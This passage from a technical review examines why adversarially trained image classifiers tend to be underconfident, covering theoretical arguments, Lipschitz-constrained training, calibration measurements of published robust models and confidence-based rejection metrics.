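The two logarithms in the loss are both defined only if $\beta < 1/2$, so the factor $1-2\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The adversarially trained output is therefore on the same side of one half as the true probability, and at least as close to one half. Two-class entropy rises as the output approaches one half, so adversarial training gives an entropy at least as high as ordinary training does. With $q = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and entropy rises from 0.33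 to 0.47 nats.

Ledda and colleagues also found that most of the published robust image classifiers they tested were underconfident on clean inputs. They acknowledge that the theorem covers only two classes and assumes training reaches a theoretical equilibrium. They describe it as a "compass" for research rather than a final theory.

### How much depends on the attack strength

The noisy-label example for linear classifiers can be used to test the lemma because its exact solution is known. In this example, 90% of labels agree with the input's sign, the budget is 0.5, and the best adversarially trained classifier has a clean confidence of 0.84. For that classifier, the attack lowers the probability of the given label by 0.143 on correctly labelled examples and by 0.084 on mislabelled ones. Using the larger shift, the lemma predicts a confidence of 0.79. It correctly predicts that confidence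 falls, but the predicted drop is nearly twice the actual one.

Most of the error comes from using one shift for both labels. Keeping them separate, the same derivation gives

$$\alpha = q(1-\beta_A-\beta_B) + \beta_A$$

which predicts 0.839, against an exact value of 0.836. This version no longer guarantees the direction, however. For $q > 1/2$, confidence falls only if $\beta_A/\beta_B$ is smaller than $q/(1-q)$. With $q = 0.9$, $\beta_A = 0.1$ and $\beta_B = 0.005$, it rises slightly, to 0.906.

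Holding $\beta$ constant is a stronger assumption than it looks, since $\beta$ depends on the network's weights and changes during training. One could just as well hold constant the attack's effect on the log-odds $s = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. If the attack always shifts $s$ by one unit against the label, the loss is

$$q\log\left(1+e^{1-s}\right) + (1-q)\log\left(1+e^{1+s}\right)$$

For $q = 0.9$ the minimum lies at $s = 3.10$, a confidence of 0.96, which is higher than without an attack.

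| Assumed effect of the attack, with $q = 0.9$ | Optimal clean confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Shifts the probability by 0.143 for both labels | 0.79 |
| Shifts the log-odds by half their size (the linear example) | 0.84 |
| Shifts the log-odds by 1 | 0.96 |

So the sign of the effect depends on how the attack's power grows with confidence, which the theorem takes as given.

Another gap is that the theorem explains lower confidence only if something else keeps $\beta$ above zero. Substituting the lemma's optimum back into its loss gives $H(q) - \log(1-2\beta)$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the true class probabilities. This grows with $\beta$, so a classifier that can make its output constant throughout the budget reaches a lower loss by doing so. Then $\beta = 0$, and confidence returns to $q$. The step function that beats every linear classifier in the noisy-label example does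 this.

When the label is certain ($q = 1$), the second term of the loss disappears, leaving $-\log(\alpha-\beta)$, which keeps falling as $\alpha$ rises to 1. The lemma's answer of $1-\beta$ holds only as the limit when $q$ approaches 1 from below. This case is common in practice because every training input has exactly one label if no image appears twice in the training set. Any conflict between labels must then come from neighbouring inputs.

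### Conflicts between neighbouring inputs

A more rigorous version of the argument uses the perturbed data instead of the attack strength. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves that when the two class distributions are perturbed in the worst way the budget allows, some optimal classifier follows the class probabilities of the perturbed distributions. These probabilities are less certain if the perturbed classes overlap more than the clean ones.

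*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) solves the case of two normal distributions with the same covariance and opposite means. In one dimension, let the means be $1$ and $-1$, the variance 1 and the classes equally common. The log-odds at input $x$ are then $2x$. The optimal attack with a budget of 0.5 moves each distribution by 0.5 towards the other, after which the log-odds are $x$. The optimal adversarially trained classifier therefore has half the logit gap at every input, the same effect as a temperature of 2, and its confidence at $x = 1$ is 0.73 instead of 0.88. The optimum is over all possible classifiers, so this drop is not caused by a restriction on the classifier.

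For a finite training set, Bhagoji and colleagues say that two inputs of opposite classes conflict if an attacker could move both to the same point. The classifier has only one output at that point, so the worst-case probabilities of the correct class for the two inputs can sum to at most 1. Minimising cross-entropy under these constraints is a convex problem. If one positive example conflicts with three negative ones, all four have equal weight, and there are no other conflicts, the optimal worst-case probabilities are 1/4 for the positive example and 3/4 for each negative one. If there are no conflicts at all, the lowest possible loss is zero, with full confidence in the correct class on every input.

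Conflicting labels do not always lower confidence on clean examples. If a positive example is at 0 and a negative one is at 1.5, an attacker who can move either by 1 can bring both to any point between 0.5 and 1. A classifier that outputs 50% in that interval and is certain on either side reaches the lowest possible loss of $\log 2$ while staying fully confident on both clean examples. Clean confidence falls only if the attacker can move an example of the other class onto the clean input itself, or if the classifier cannot change so abruptly.

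On standard image datasets, conflicts between training examples are rare at the usual budgets. Bhagoji and colleagues computed their bound for 5,000 training images from each of two classes. It stayed at zero for Euclidean budgets up to about 3 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and up to about 4 on CIFAR-10, where the usual Euclidean budget is 0.5. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured distances by the largest change in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes was 0.212 apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can make two images identical only if they are within 0.062 of each other. Two other datasets had wide gaps between classes, except for a few images that were very noisy or were duplicates with different labels.

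Networks can use these gaps, at least on training data. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of training images and 44% of test images under a ten-step PGD attack. Conflicting training labels therefore probably don't explain why CIFAR-10 models have low confidence.

The underlying image distribution may still contain conflicts that do not appear in the sample. Bhagoji and colleagues found that their bound rose as they added training images. With 100-dimensional normally distributed data, they also found perturbation budgets at which the sampled points had no conflicts even though the distributions overlapped.

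Where conflicting labels are common, adversarial training approaches the high minimum loss they impose. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, a network trained with a very large Euclidean budget of 5 reached a training loss of 0.451 nats under attack. The minimum possible was 0.401, and always answering 50% would give 0.693.

### Limited sensitivity

The other argument concerns the classifier's limited sensitivity to its input. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if moving the input by a Euclidean distance $d$ moves its vector of logits by at most $Ld$. The gap between two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt2\,Ld$, which requires one logit to rise and the other to fall by the same amount.

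Now take two inputs a distance $d$ apart, one from class A and one from class B. If the classifier favours A by a logit gap $s$ at the first input and B by a gap $s'$ at the second, then $s + s' \le \sqrt2\,Ld$. At least one of the two gaps is no larger than $Ld/\sqrt2$, so confidence on that input is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{Ld}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The limit on confidence still holds with more than two classes, because the extra classes can only take probability away from the first two. For inputs 0.1 apart, the limit is 0.52 when $L = 1$ and 0.91 when $L = 32$. A classifier with limited sensitivity therefore cannot predict different labels for two nearby inputs with certainty, even if there is no doubt about the correct labels.

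*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) stated the converse, that any classifier with zero training error must have a large Lipschitz constant $L$ if training points from different classes are close together. Chiron and colleagues apply this idea to entropy. If the true class probabilities change sharply between neighbouring regions, a network with a small enough $L$ can only fit a smoothed version of them, which has higher entropy than the true probabilities.

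This is also why the certified radius is the margin (the correct logit minus the largest other logit) divided by $\sqrt2\,L$. To change the prediction, an attack must reduce the margin to zero. Temperature scales the margin and $L$ by the same factor, so it doesn't change the radius.

### Choosing the Lipschitz constant by calibration

Chiron and colleagues call the relationship between $T$ and $L$ a duality because rescaling a network's logits rescales its Lipschitz constant by the same factor. The equivalence is exact for a trained network, but limiting $L$ during training has a different effect because the network learns different features.

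Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the constant $L$ fixed at values from 1 to 128, and also rescaled the logits of the $L = 1$ network. The best-calibrated network had $L$ near 32, but the $L = 1$ network needed its logits multiplied by only about 1.85. They attribute most of this mismatch to accuracy, since the $L = 1$ network makes far more mistakes and should therefore be less confident.

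Their method, LiST, searches for the calibrated constant $L$ during training. After each epoch, it finds the best temperature $T$ on held-out data and replaces $L$ with $L/T$, which lowers $L$ if the model is overconfident and raises it if the model is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final constants within 3% of one another. Once $L$ has settled, LiST fixes it and trains the model for another 100 epochs with the held-out data included.

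Chiron and colleagues also prove that the trained network is calibrated for some value of the constant $L$, in the sense that its best temperature is 1. They assume that the trained network varies continuously with $L$ and that it is underconfident at some small value of $L$ and overconfident at some larger one. By the intermediate value theorem, the best temperature is then 1 at some value of $L$ between these two, and possibly at more than one.

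The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over three runs. Mean confidence is the sum of accuracy and signed calibration error. AutoAttack used a Euclidean budget of 0.5, and the certificates cover a smaller budget of 0.14.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Signed calibration error (points) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 97.7 | +4.7 | 0.3 | – |
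| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.0 | 94.6 | +7.6 | 61.9 | – |
| $L = 1$ | 63.1 | 40.1 | −23.0 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| $L = 4$ | 78.2 | 64.7 | −13.5 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| $L = 32$ | 86.7 | 88.2 | +1.5 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| $L = 128$ | 88.6 | 94.1 | +5.5 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 86.4 | −0.2 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST with a margin term | 76.9 | 77.0 | +0.1 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

As the limited-sensitivity argument predicts, the fixed-$L$ networks become steadily more confident as the limit loosens. But the narrow-gap bound does not explain all of the underconfidence at $L = 1$. In the pair of CIFAR-10 classes that Bhagoji and colleagues tested, conflicts began at a budget of about 4, so the closest images from opposite classes were about 8 apart. At that distance, a two-class network with $L = 1$ could still have a confidence of 0.997 on both images. Actual training evidently falls well short of that confidence,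 and separating ten classes is harder than separating two.

The calibrated constant also depends on the dataset and its size. With LiST, the constant was 34.7 on CIFAR-10, 25.0 on CIFAR-100 and 14.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. The last two figures come from single runs, with accuracies of 57.3% and 42.8% and calibration errors of 1.6 and 2.1 percentage points. Reducing the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 lowered the constant to 5.2. Chiron and colleagues attribute the drop to a simpler task. It may also reflect overfitting, since a model can more easily fit a small training set with confidence that does not carry over to new images.

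Certified accuracy was less stable than calibration. It averaged 34.5% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 1.8, but a separate run reported with the other datasets reached only 25.8%.

### Do adversarially trained networks have limited sensitivity?

A Lipschitz constraint limits the output's rate of change everywhere, while adversarial training penalises only harmful changes within the budget around each training input. The table shows that the two methods can produce very different results. The PGD-trained network had the highest AutoAttack accuracy and a mean confidence of 94.6%. Its confidence was three percentage points lower than the ordinarily trained network's, but its accuracy was six points lower, so it was the more overconfident of the two.

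Adversarial training reduces sensitivity near the data. For each test image, Yang and colleagues searched within the perturbation budget for the largest ratio of change in the network's outputs to perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, this ratio averaged 426 for ordinary training, 26 for adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with a penalty weight of 6. On a subset of ImageNet, the averages were about 32,000, 288 and 201, in the same order. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also measured smaller local Lipschitz constants for adversarial training methods than for ordinary training.

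These figures mix sensitivity with logit scale. If they describe logits, as their size suggests, dividing the logits by a temperature of 16 would lower the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's figure to 27 without making it more robust. Robustness depends on sensitivity relative to the margin. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a guaranteed radius that depends on the margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues' data also suggest that the margin matters. Their network trained with a gradient penalty had a constant of 29, almost as low as the adversarially trained network's 26, but its accuracy under PGD was 21%, compared with 44% for the adversarially trained network.

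Neither set of measurements divides sensitivity by the margin. Accuracy under attack gives indirect evidence about this ratio, because it does not depend on logit scale if the attack works properly. Yang and colleagues' ordinary network had 0% accuracy under PGD, so the attack could remove the margin on every image the network had classified correctly. Their adversarially trained network still classified 44% of images correctly, so PGD could not remove the margin on those. Adversarial training therefore lowers sensitivity relative to margin, but this does not by itself lower confidence, because a network can lower the ratio by enlarging the margin.

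High confidence at one input also does not indicate how stable the output is nearby. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and low loss at a point and still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant there.

The narrow-gap argument applies to adversarially trained networks only if their low sensitivity extends across the space between classes. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) notes that the local Lipschitz constants of such networks can be much smaller than the global one.

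In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart. If the average rate of 26 held all the way between them, the logit gap could change by at most 5.6, and confidence on at least one of the images could not exceed 0.94. But the attack budget covers only 0.031 around each image. Over the remaining 0.15, the adversarial loss places no direct limit on how steeply the output changes, so the network can be nearly constant around both images and still classify each with confidence near 1.

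## Measurements of confidence in published robust models

Most published robust image classifiers are underconfident on clean images. The gap between accuracy and confidence reaches 39 percentage points, and its size depends more on the training recipe than on the model's robustness. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Grabinski and colleagues compared robust models with normally trained networks of the same architecture, while Ledda and colleagues tested only robust models and measured whether they were overconfident or underconfident. Neither study isolates the effect of adversarial training, because published recipes also differ from normal training in their data, losses and regularisation.

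### Earlier observations

The adversarially trained network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014 still averaged 81.4% confidence on the adversarial examples it misclassified. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell found in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (2017) that adversarial training can smooth a network's predictions, though Grabinski and colleagues note that the paper gave no systematic overview.

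Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks with standard training were overconfident on the inputs that were easiest to attack. This suggests that overconfidence should fall if training makes those inputs harder to attack. It might not, however, because a network's predicted class could become more stable while its confidence stays just as high.

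### Robust models and their standard counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues took 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard for attacks that limit the change to each pixel: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 (similar small images in a hundred classes) and 5 for ImageNet. For each CIFAR architecture, they trained a control without adversarial training or extra data. Their training recipe worked poorly on ImageNet, so they used existing networks with standard training as controls there. They recorded mean confidence separately for correct and wrong predictions on clean images, images perturbed by PGD, and images perturbed by Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

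On clean CIFAR-10 images, the controls were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The robust models were generally less confident in both cases. The paper shows mean confidence in scatter plots without printing the numbers, so it shows that confidence was lower but not by how much.

Two robust models and their two controls had much lower confidence than the rest. One architecture is an ensemble of three pretrained networks. The other normalises the features and class weights of the last layer, which limits the logits. If both have length 1, every logit is a cosine between −1 and 1, and confidence over ten classes cannot exceed about 0.45 unless the network multiplies the logits by a constant. The controls also had low confidence, so the architectures must account for much of the difference from the other models.

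Under PGD, the controls were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones, while the robust models remained more confident when correct. This is partly because PGD keeps increasing the loss after the predicted class has changed, which pushes the probability of a wrong class towards 1 on a network that is easily fooled. Square Attack stops once the class changes, which should leave the image near the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

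The robust models' mean confidence hardly changed under Square Attack, while the controls' varied widely. The CIFAR-10 controls kept roughly 65% to 80% accuracy under it, at least as high as the robust models'. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models overfit to the attacks used in training. Another possible explanation is that the attack was weak. On ImageNet, Square Attack cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 11.5%, while the robust models kept between 42% and 61%.

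Robust models also had lower confidence on errors than the controls on CIFAR-100. The controls were less confident on this harder dataset than on CIFAR-10, but the robust models behaved much the same on both. Robust models had lower confidence on errors on ImageNet as well, but Grabinski and colleagues consider five ImageNet models too few to generalise from. They also tested the CIFAR-10 models on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, and the robust models generally had much lower confidence on errors.

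Lower confidence on errors is limited evidence of good uncertainty estimates, because raising the softmax temperature of an ordinary network also lowers that confidence without changing any predictions. On clean images, the robust models and the controls were about equally good at giving correct predictions higher confidence than wrong ones.

The averages also cover different images. A control with 95% accuracy gets 5% of the images wrong, while a robust model with 87% accuracy gets 13% wrong, including many that the control classifies correctly. Comparing only the images that both models get wrong would remove this difference.

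### A calibration error of 0.67

Grabinski and colleagues also report expected calibration error, averaged over the models in each group:

| Models | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The figure of 0.67 for standard CIFAR-10 models on clean images cannot be ordinary ECE. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is no larger than the sum of their distances from 1:

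$$\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \le \bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)+\bigl(1-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

Averaging over the bins gives

$$\text{ECE} \le (1-\text{accuracy})+(1-\text{mean confidence})$$

A model with 95% accuracy and 97% mean confidence can have an ECE of at most 0.08. The clean accuracies listed for the 49 controls average 92.2%, so their average ECE could be 0.67 only if their average confidence were about 0.40 or lower. But the same paper describes them as highly confident in all their predictions.

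The three figures for the CIFAR-10 controls are also suspiciously similar. These networks classify about 92% of clean images correctly, but at most about 18% under PGD. If their confidence stays high throughout, ordinary ECE should be small on clean images and very large under PGD.

One possible explanation is that the paper defines a family of calibration errors, which raise each gap to a power $p$, average the results, and take the $p$-th root. Ordinary ECE is the case $p = 1$, and the paper does not state which power the table uses. A larger $p$ gives more weight to large gaps. But no gap exceeds 1, so if the ordinary ECE is at most 0.08, the version with power $p$ is at most $0.08^{1/p}$. This bound is 0.28 for $p = 2$ and reaches 0.67 only when $p$ exceeds 6.

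Alternatively, the table or its charts may mix up ECE and confidence on errors. In Grabinski and colleagues' shorter workshop version, the CIFAR-10 bar charts of "overconfidence", their term for confidence on errors, have the same three vertical scales as the charts labelled ECE in the later supplement. A confidence on errors of 0.67 would be plausible for standard networks, but 0.19 would be remarkably low for robust ones, because confidence over ten classes cannot fall below 0.10. The matching scales are therefore only a hint of a mix-up, and it remains unclear what 0.67 measures.

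The robust models' 0.19, by contrast, is a plausible ordinary ECE. It equals the average size of the signed errors that Ledda and colleagues found in 15 robust CIFAR-10 models. If the standard models' true ECE is near 0.05, as in the ordinary network that Chiron and colleagues trained in 2026, then robust models are worse calibrated than standard ones on clean CIFAR-10 images. That would agree with the RobustBench measurements by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues and resolve the apparent conflict between the two papers.

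The CIFAR-100 figures stay within the limit because accuracy is much lower there, but they barely differ on clean images. Under PGD, the robust models' figure is slightly higher, although the table's caption describes it as significantly lower on all samples. Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE means little when a model gets nearly everything wrong, because it then reduces to the average confidence on errors.

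The workshop version concluded that adversarial training "provides better calibrated models". The longer version states more cautiously that robust models are not always better calibrated than standard ones, especially on clean data, but are consistently less confident when they are wrong.

### Pooling and activation layers

Grabinski and colleagues found that some adversarially trained networks keep high confidence in their correct predictions. One group uses frequency low cut pooling, which removes high frequencies from the network's internal feature maps before shrinking them. Ordinary pooling can turn those frequencies into false patterns, an effect called aliasing. The researchers trained ten networks with frequency low cut pooling from different random starts, using a one-step attack. On both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, these networks were confident when right and less so when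 wrong, and their confidence varied little among correct predictions. The confidence of an adversarially trained network of the same size with ordinary pooling varied much more.

A network with learnable activation functions also kept high confidence in its correct predictions, and it was less confident in its wrong ones than a network of the same size with standard training.

These cases show that adversarial training does not force low confidence on correct predictions. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the layers, because the networks in each comparison come from different research groups with different training recipes. Grabinski and colleagues call their evidence on activation functions sparse because it rests on a single model. On corrupted images, they found that either layer had a marginal effect on how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions.

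### Direction of the error on clean images

Ledda and colleagues measured the signed calibration error of 15 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, all from RobustBench, on 8,000 test images per dataset.

The paper's printed formula subtracts accuracy from confidence, which would make positive values overconfidence, but its text treats positive values as underconfidence. The calibration curves support the text, since most lie above the diagonal, where accuracy exceeds confidence. If the text is right, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 7 of the 8 ImageNet models were underconfident, and the other two models were overconfident by one percentage point each.

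The table below identifies models by their RobustBench names (first author and year). The robust accuracy figures come from the leaderboard.

| CIFAR-10 model | Architecture | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Underconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli 2022 | ResNet-18 | 85.7 | 52.5 | 39 |
| Cui 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.2 | 67.7 | 32 |
| Wang 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4 | 67.3 | 29 |
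| Wang 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 27 |
| Peng 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3 | 71.1 | 27 |
| Addepalli 2021 | ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 51.1 | 26 |
| Pang 2022 | WideResNet-70-16 | 89.0 | 63.4 | 20 |
| Rebuffi 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.2 | 66.6 | 19 |
| Xu 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7 | 63.9 | 15 |
| Sehwag 2021 | ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 14 |
| Sehwag 2021 | ResNet-152 | 87.3 | 62.8 | 11 |
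| Gowal 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5 | 63.4 | 10 |
| Engstrom 2019 | ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 49.3 | 9 |
| Gowal 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7 | 66.1 | 9 |
| Kang 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.7 | 64.2 | −1 |

Subtracting the last column from clean accuracy gives a rough mean confidence. It is about 78% for Engstrom 2019, the only CIFAR-10 model in the set that uses adversarial training on the original images alone. It is about 47% for Addepalli 2022, which is almost equally accurate.

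The smallest values in the table are less certain than the largest. Ledda and colleagues define the confidence of each bin as its midpoint, not the average confidence of the predictions in it. With ten bins, for example, a prediction made at 0.99 counts as 0.95. This can make a model with many very confident predictions look up to five points more underconfident than it is. The error is too small to explain a 39-point gap, but it could account for much of a 9-point gap.

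The exception on CIFAR-10 is Kang 2021. Its design tends to hide useful gradients from attacks, so Ledda and colleagues treat their own attack results for it as unreliable. The exception on ImageNet is Wong 2020, which uses single-step attacks in training. The other ImageNet ResNets were underconfident by 6 to 11 points, and four newer, more accurate networks based on the Swin and ConvNeXt architectures by 16 to 19 points.

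The entropy distributions on clean CIFAR-10 images took two main shapes:

- **Concentrated near zero.** Engstrom 2019, both Gowal models and the larger Sehwag model had most of their predictions at low entropy, with a peak near 0.1 nats and a mean of about 0.6. These models are certain about many images and uncertain about a minority.
- **Spread out.** Cui 2023, Peng 2023 and both Wang models had a nearly uniform distribution between 0.6 and 1.8 nats.

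An entropy of 0.6 nats over ten classes means that confidence is at most 0.89. The four models with spread-out distributions therefore have confidence below about 0.89 on almost every image, including easy ones, although they classify 92% to 93% of images correctly.

The remaining CIFAR-10 models do not clearly belong to either group. On ImageNet, the entropy distributions of the Engstrom, Wong and larger Salman models peaked near 0.2 nats, with many predictions having entropies between 1 and 5 nats.

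### Recipe, model size and robustness

The training recipe evidently affects underconfidence much more than model size does. Ledda and colleagues tested six of the recipes in two model sizes, three on each dataset. In every case the larger model was less underconfident, but only by one to three points. The smaller and larger Wang models, for example, differ by two points, while the smaller Wang and Gowal models differ by 19, though both use WideResNet-28-10.

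Robust accuracy does not explain the spread either. Engstrom 2019 and the two Addepalli models all have robust accuracy between 49% and 53%, yet their underconfidence ranges from 9 to 39 points. Rebuffi 2021 and the larger Gowal model use the same architecture and have robust accuracy of about 67% and 66%, but the Rebuffi model is more than twice as underconfident.

In Ledda and colleagues' short summary of the training recipes, the most underconfident models have little in common. Addepalli 2022 uses a new augmentation strategy, which alters the training images at random. Addepalli 2021 targets larger perturbation budgets, and larger budgets lower confidence in the model from the linear example with conflicting labels. Cui 2023 changes the divergence term in the loss, Wang 2023 uses images from improved generative models, and Peng 2023 redesigns the network's residual blocks. The summary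 omits the hyperparameters, which are in the original papers, so the spread in confidence can't be attributed to any one ingredient from the summary alone.

### Confounds

All 23 models that Ledda and colleagues evaluated are adversarially trained. The results show that robust models are underconfident, but they don't show how much adversarial training changed confidence, because there is no control model with standard training. Grabinski and colleagues included such controls, but their robust models differ from the controls in several ways besides adversarial training.

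A less accurate model should also be less confident. The 49 robust CIFAR-10 models have an average clean accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 92.2% for the controls, so their confidence should be about five points lower. Signed calibration error accounts for this difference, and by that measure most robust models are still underconfident. The newer ImageNet models are both more accurate and more underconfident than the older ones, so lower accuracy is not the cause of their greater underconfidence.

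The controls were all trained with the same recipe, which did not suit every architecture. Some WideResNet-28-10 controls reached 95.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while others listed under the same name reached only 88.2%. In 10 of the 49 pairs, the robust model was more accurate than its control. The recipe also used a strong weight decay of 0.01, which tends to lower confidence and would therefore understate the difference in confidence between the robust models and their controls.

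The 49 controls have only 23 distinct accuracies, because the same control can be paired with several robust models that share its architecture. Sixteen of the robust models also come from four papers. The 49 pairs therefore provide fewer than 49 independent comparisons.

**Extra and generated data.** Many of the robust models, but none of the controls, were trained on extra images. More data usually reduces overfitting, and therefore overconfidence. Generated images could also lower confidence directly if some have wrong or ambiguous labels. But the two Gowal models, trained with generated images, are at most one point further from calibration than Engstrom 2019, which uses only the original data. Generated data alone is evidently not enough to produce the largest gaps.

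TRADES-type losses penalise the difference between clean and perturbed outputs, which can favour low confidence even where plain adversarial training favours high confidence. Suppose the true class's logit in a two-class network exceeds the other by 3 on a clean image and by 1 after the attack. Halving all the logits changes the losses as follows, with a penalty weight of 6 for TRADES.

| Quantity | Original logits | Halved logits |
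|---|---|---|
| Clean confidence | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Plain adversarial loss | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Divergence between outputs | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| TRADES loss | 1.69 | 0.83 |

Halving the logits increases the plain adversarial loss but halves the TRADES loss. Like any change of temperature, it does not affect robustness. A set of published models that mixes the two losses therefore cannot show the effect of either one alone.

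Many recipes for robust models may already include label smoothing, an explicit regulariser that raises entropy. Smoothing that spreads 10% of the target evenly over ten classes leaves 0.91 on the true class. A network that fitted these targets exactly would have an entropy of 0.50 nats, even on the easiest images. The Cui, Peng and Wang models have a similar lower limit of about 0.6 nats, but a strong TRADES penalty could also keep their confidence from approaching 1. Smoothing at this level would explain only a small part of a 30-point gap.

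### Results outside the leaderboard

Adversarially trained models can also be overconfident. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network that Chiron and colleagues tested in 2026 was overconfident by 7.6 points, whereas Engstrom 2019, with the same clean accuracy of 87%, was underconfident by 9. Chiron and colleagues tested robustness with a Euclidean budget, while the RobustBench models discussed above are for per-pixel budgets. The type and size of the perturbation budget used in training, the length of training and the choice of regularisation could each explain part of the difference.

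Adversarial training also barely changed confidence in the film-review classifiers that Raina and colleagues studied in 2024.

For language models, *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing entropy with sensitivity instead of accuracy. Its score for an input $x$ is

$$S(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

where $S$ is the average divergence between the model's outputs on $x$ and on slightly changed versions of it, such as paraphrases, $H$ is the entropy of the output on $x$, and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. A positive score means that the output changes more than its entropy would suggest. But the score depends on temperature too. A high enough temperature makes every output nearly uniform, which brings $S$ close to zero and $H$ close to its maximum, so any model can get a negative score without becoming more robust. A comparison between ordinary and adversarially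 trained language models would therefore have to match their temperatures first.

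## Rejecting inputs by confidence: benchmark results

A selective classifier predicts only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains, for instance by passing the input to a person. Adversarial training usually lowers confidence, so a robust model abstains more often than a standard one at the same cut-off. On clean CIFAR images, however, confidence separates errors from correct predictions about equally well in robust and standard classifiers. Under PGD attacks, it separates them much better in robust models, but the measured advantage depends on how the attack works, and the most detailed benchmark includes no attack aimed at the rejection rule.

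### Level and ranking

Let $\kappa(x)$ be the confidence at input $x$ and $\tau$ the threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier accepts, and selective risk is its error rate on them:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\bigl(\kappa(x) \ge \tau\bigr), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P\bigl(\text{wrong} \mid \kappa(x) \ge \tau\bigr)$$

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. The five invented predictions below are sorted by confidence, and each row shows the coverage and risk from accepting every prediction down to that row.

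| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage (%) | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | right | 40 | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60 | 33 |
| 0.70 | right | 80 | 25 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 100 | 40 |

AURC is the average of the last column, 19.7%. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong prediction, in which the correct prediction has the higher confidence. This holds for five of the six pairs here, so AUROC is 83%. Random confidences would give 50% on average. AUROC measures only the ranking, while AURC also rises when a model makes more errors.

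Halving every confidence in the table would change neither metric, but a threshold of 0.85 would then accept nothing. Similarly, in the noisy-label example for linear classifiers, the standard model and the model trained with a budget of 0.5 are both right 90% of the time. The standard model has a confidence of 0.90 on every input and the robust model has 0.84, so a threshold of 0.85 accepts every input from the standard model and none from the robust one.

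Published models can fail in the same way. Four of the CIFAR-10 models that Ledda and colleagues measured have confidence below about 0.89 on almost every clean image. A threshold of 0.9 would reject nearly all their predictions, although 92% to 93% are correct.

An operator can correct for a shift in overall confidence by choosing a new threshold on held-out data, such as the value that accepts 80% of inputs. A new threshold cannot fix a poor ranking of predictions by confidence, because if an error has higher confidence than a correct prediction, every threshold that rejects the error also rejects the correct prediction.

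With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking unchanged, because confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. With more classes, it can change the ranking. For example, at a temperature of 1, the logits (2, 1, −10) give a confidence of 0.73, and (2, 0.5, 0.5) give 0.69. At a temperature of 0.25, the first confidence becomes 0.98 and the second 0.995.

### Robust models and their standard counterparts

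Grabinski and colleagues used ROC curves to test how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. These curves plot the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of errors accepted as the confidence threshold falls, and AUROC is the area under the curve. They averaged the curves over all robust models and over all standard ones. On clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the two average curves were very similar.

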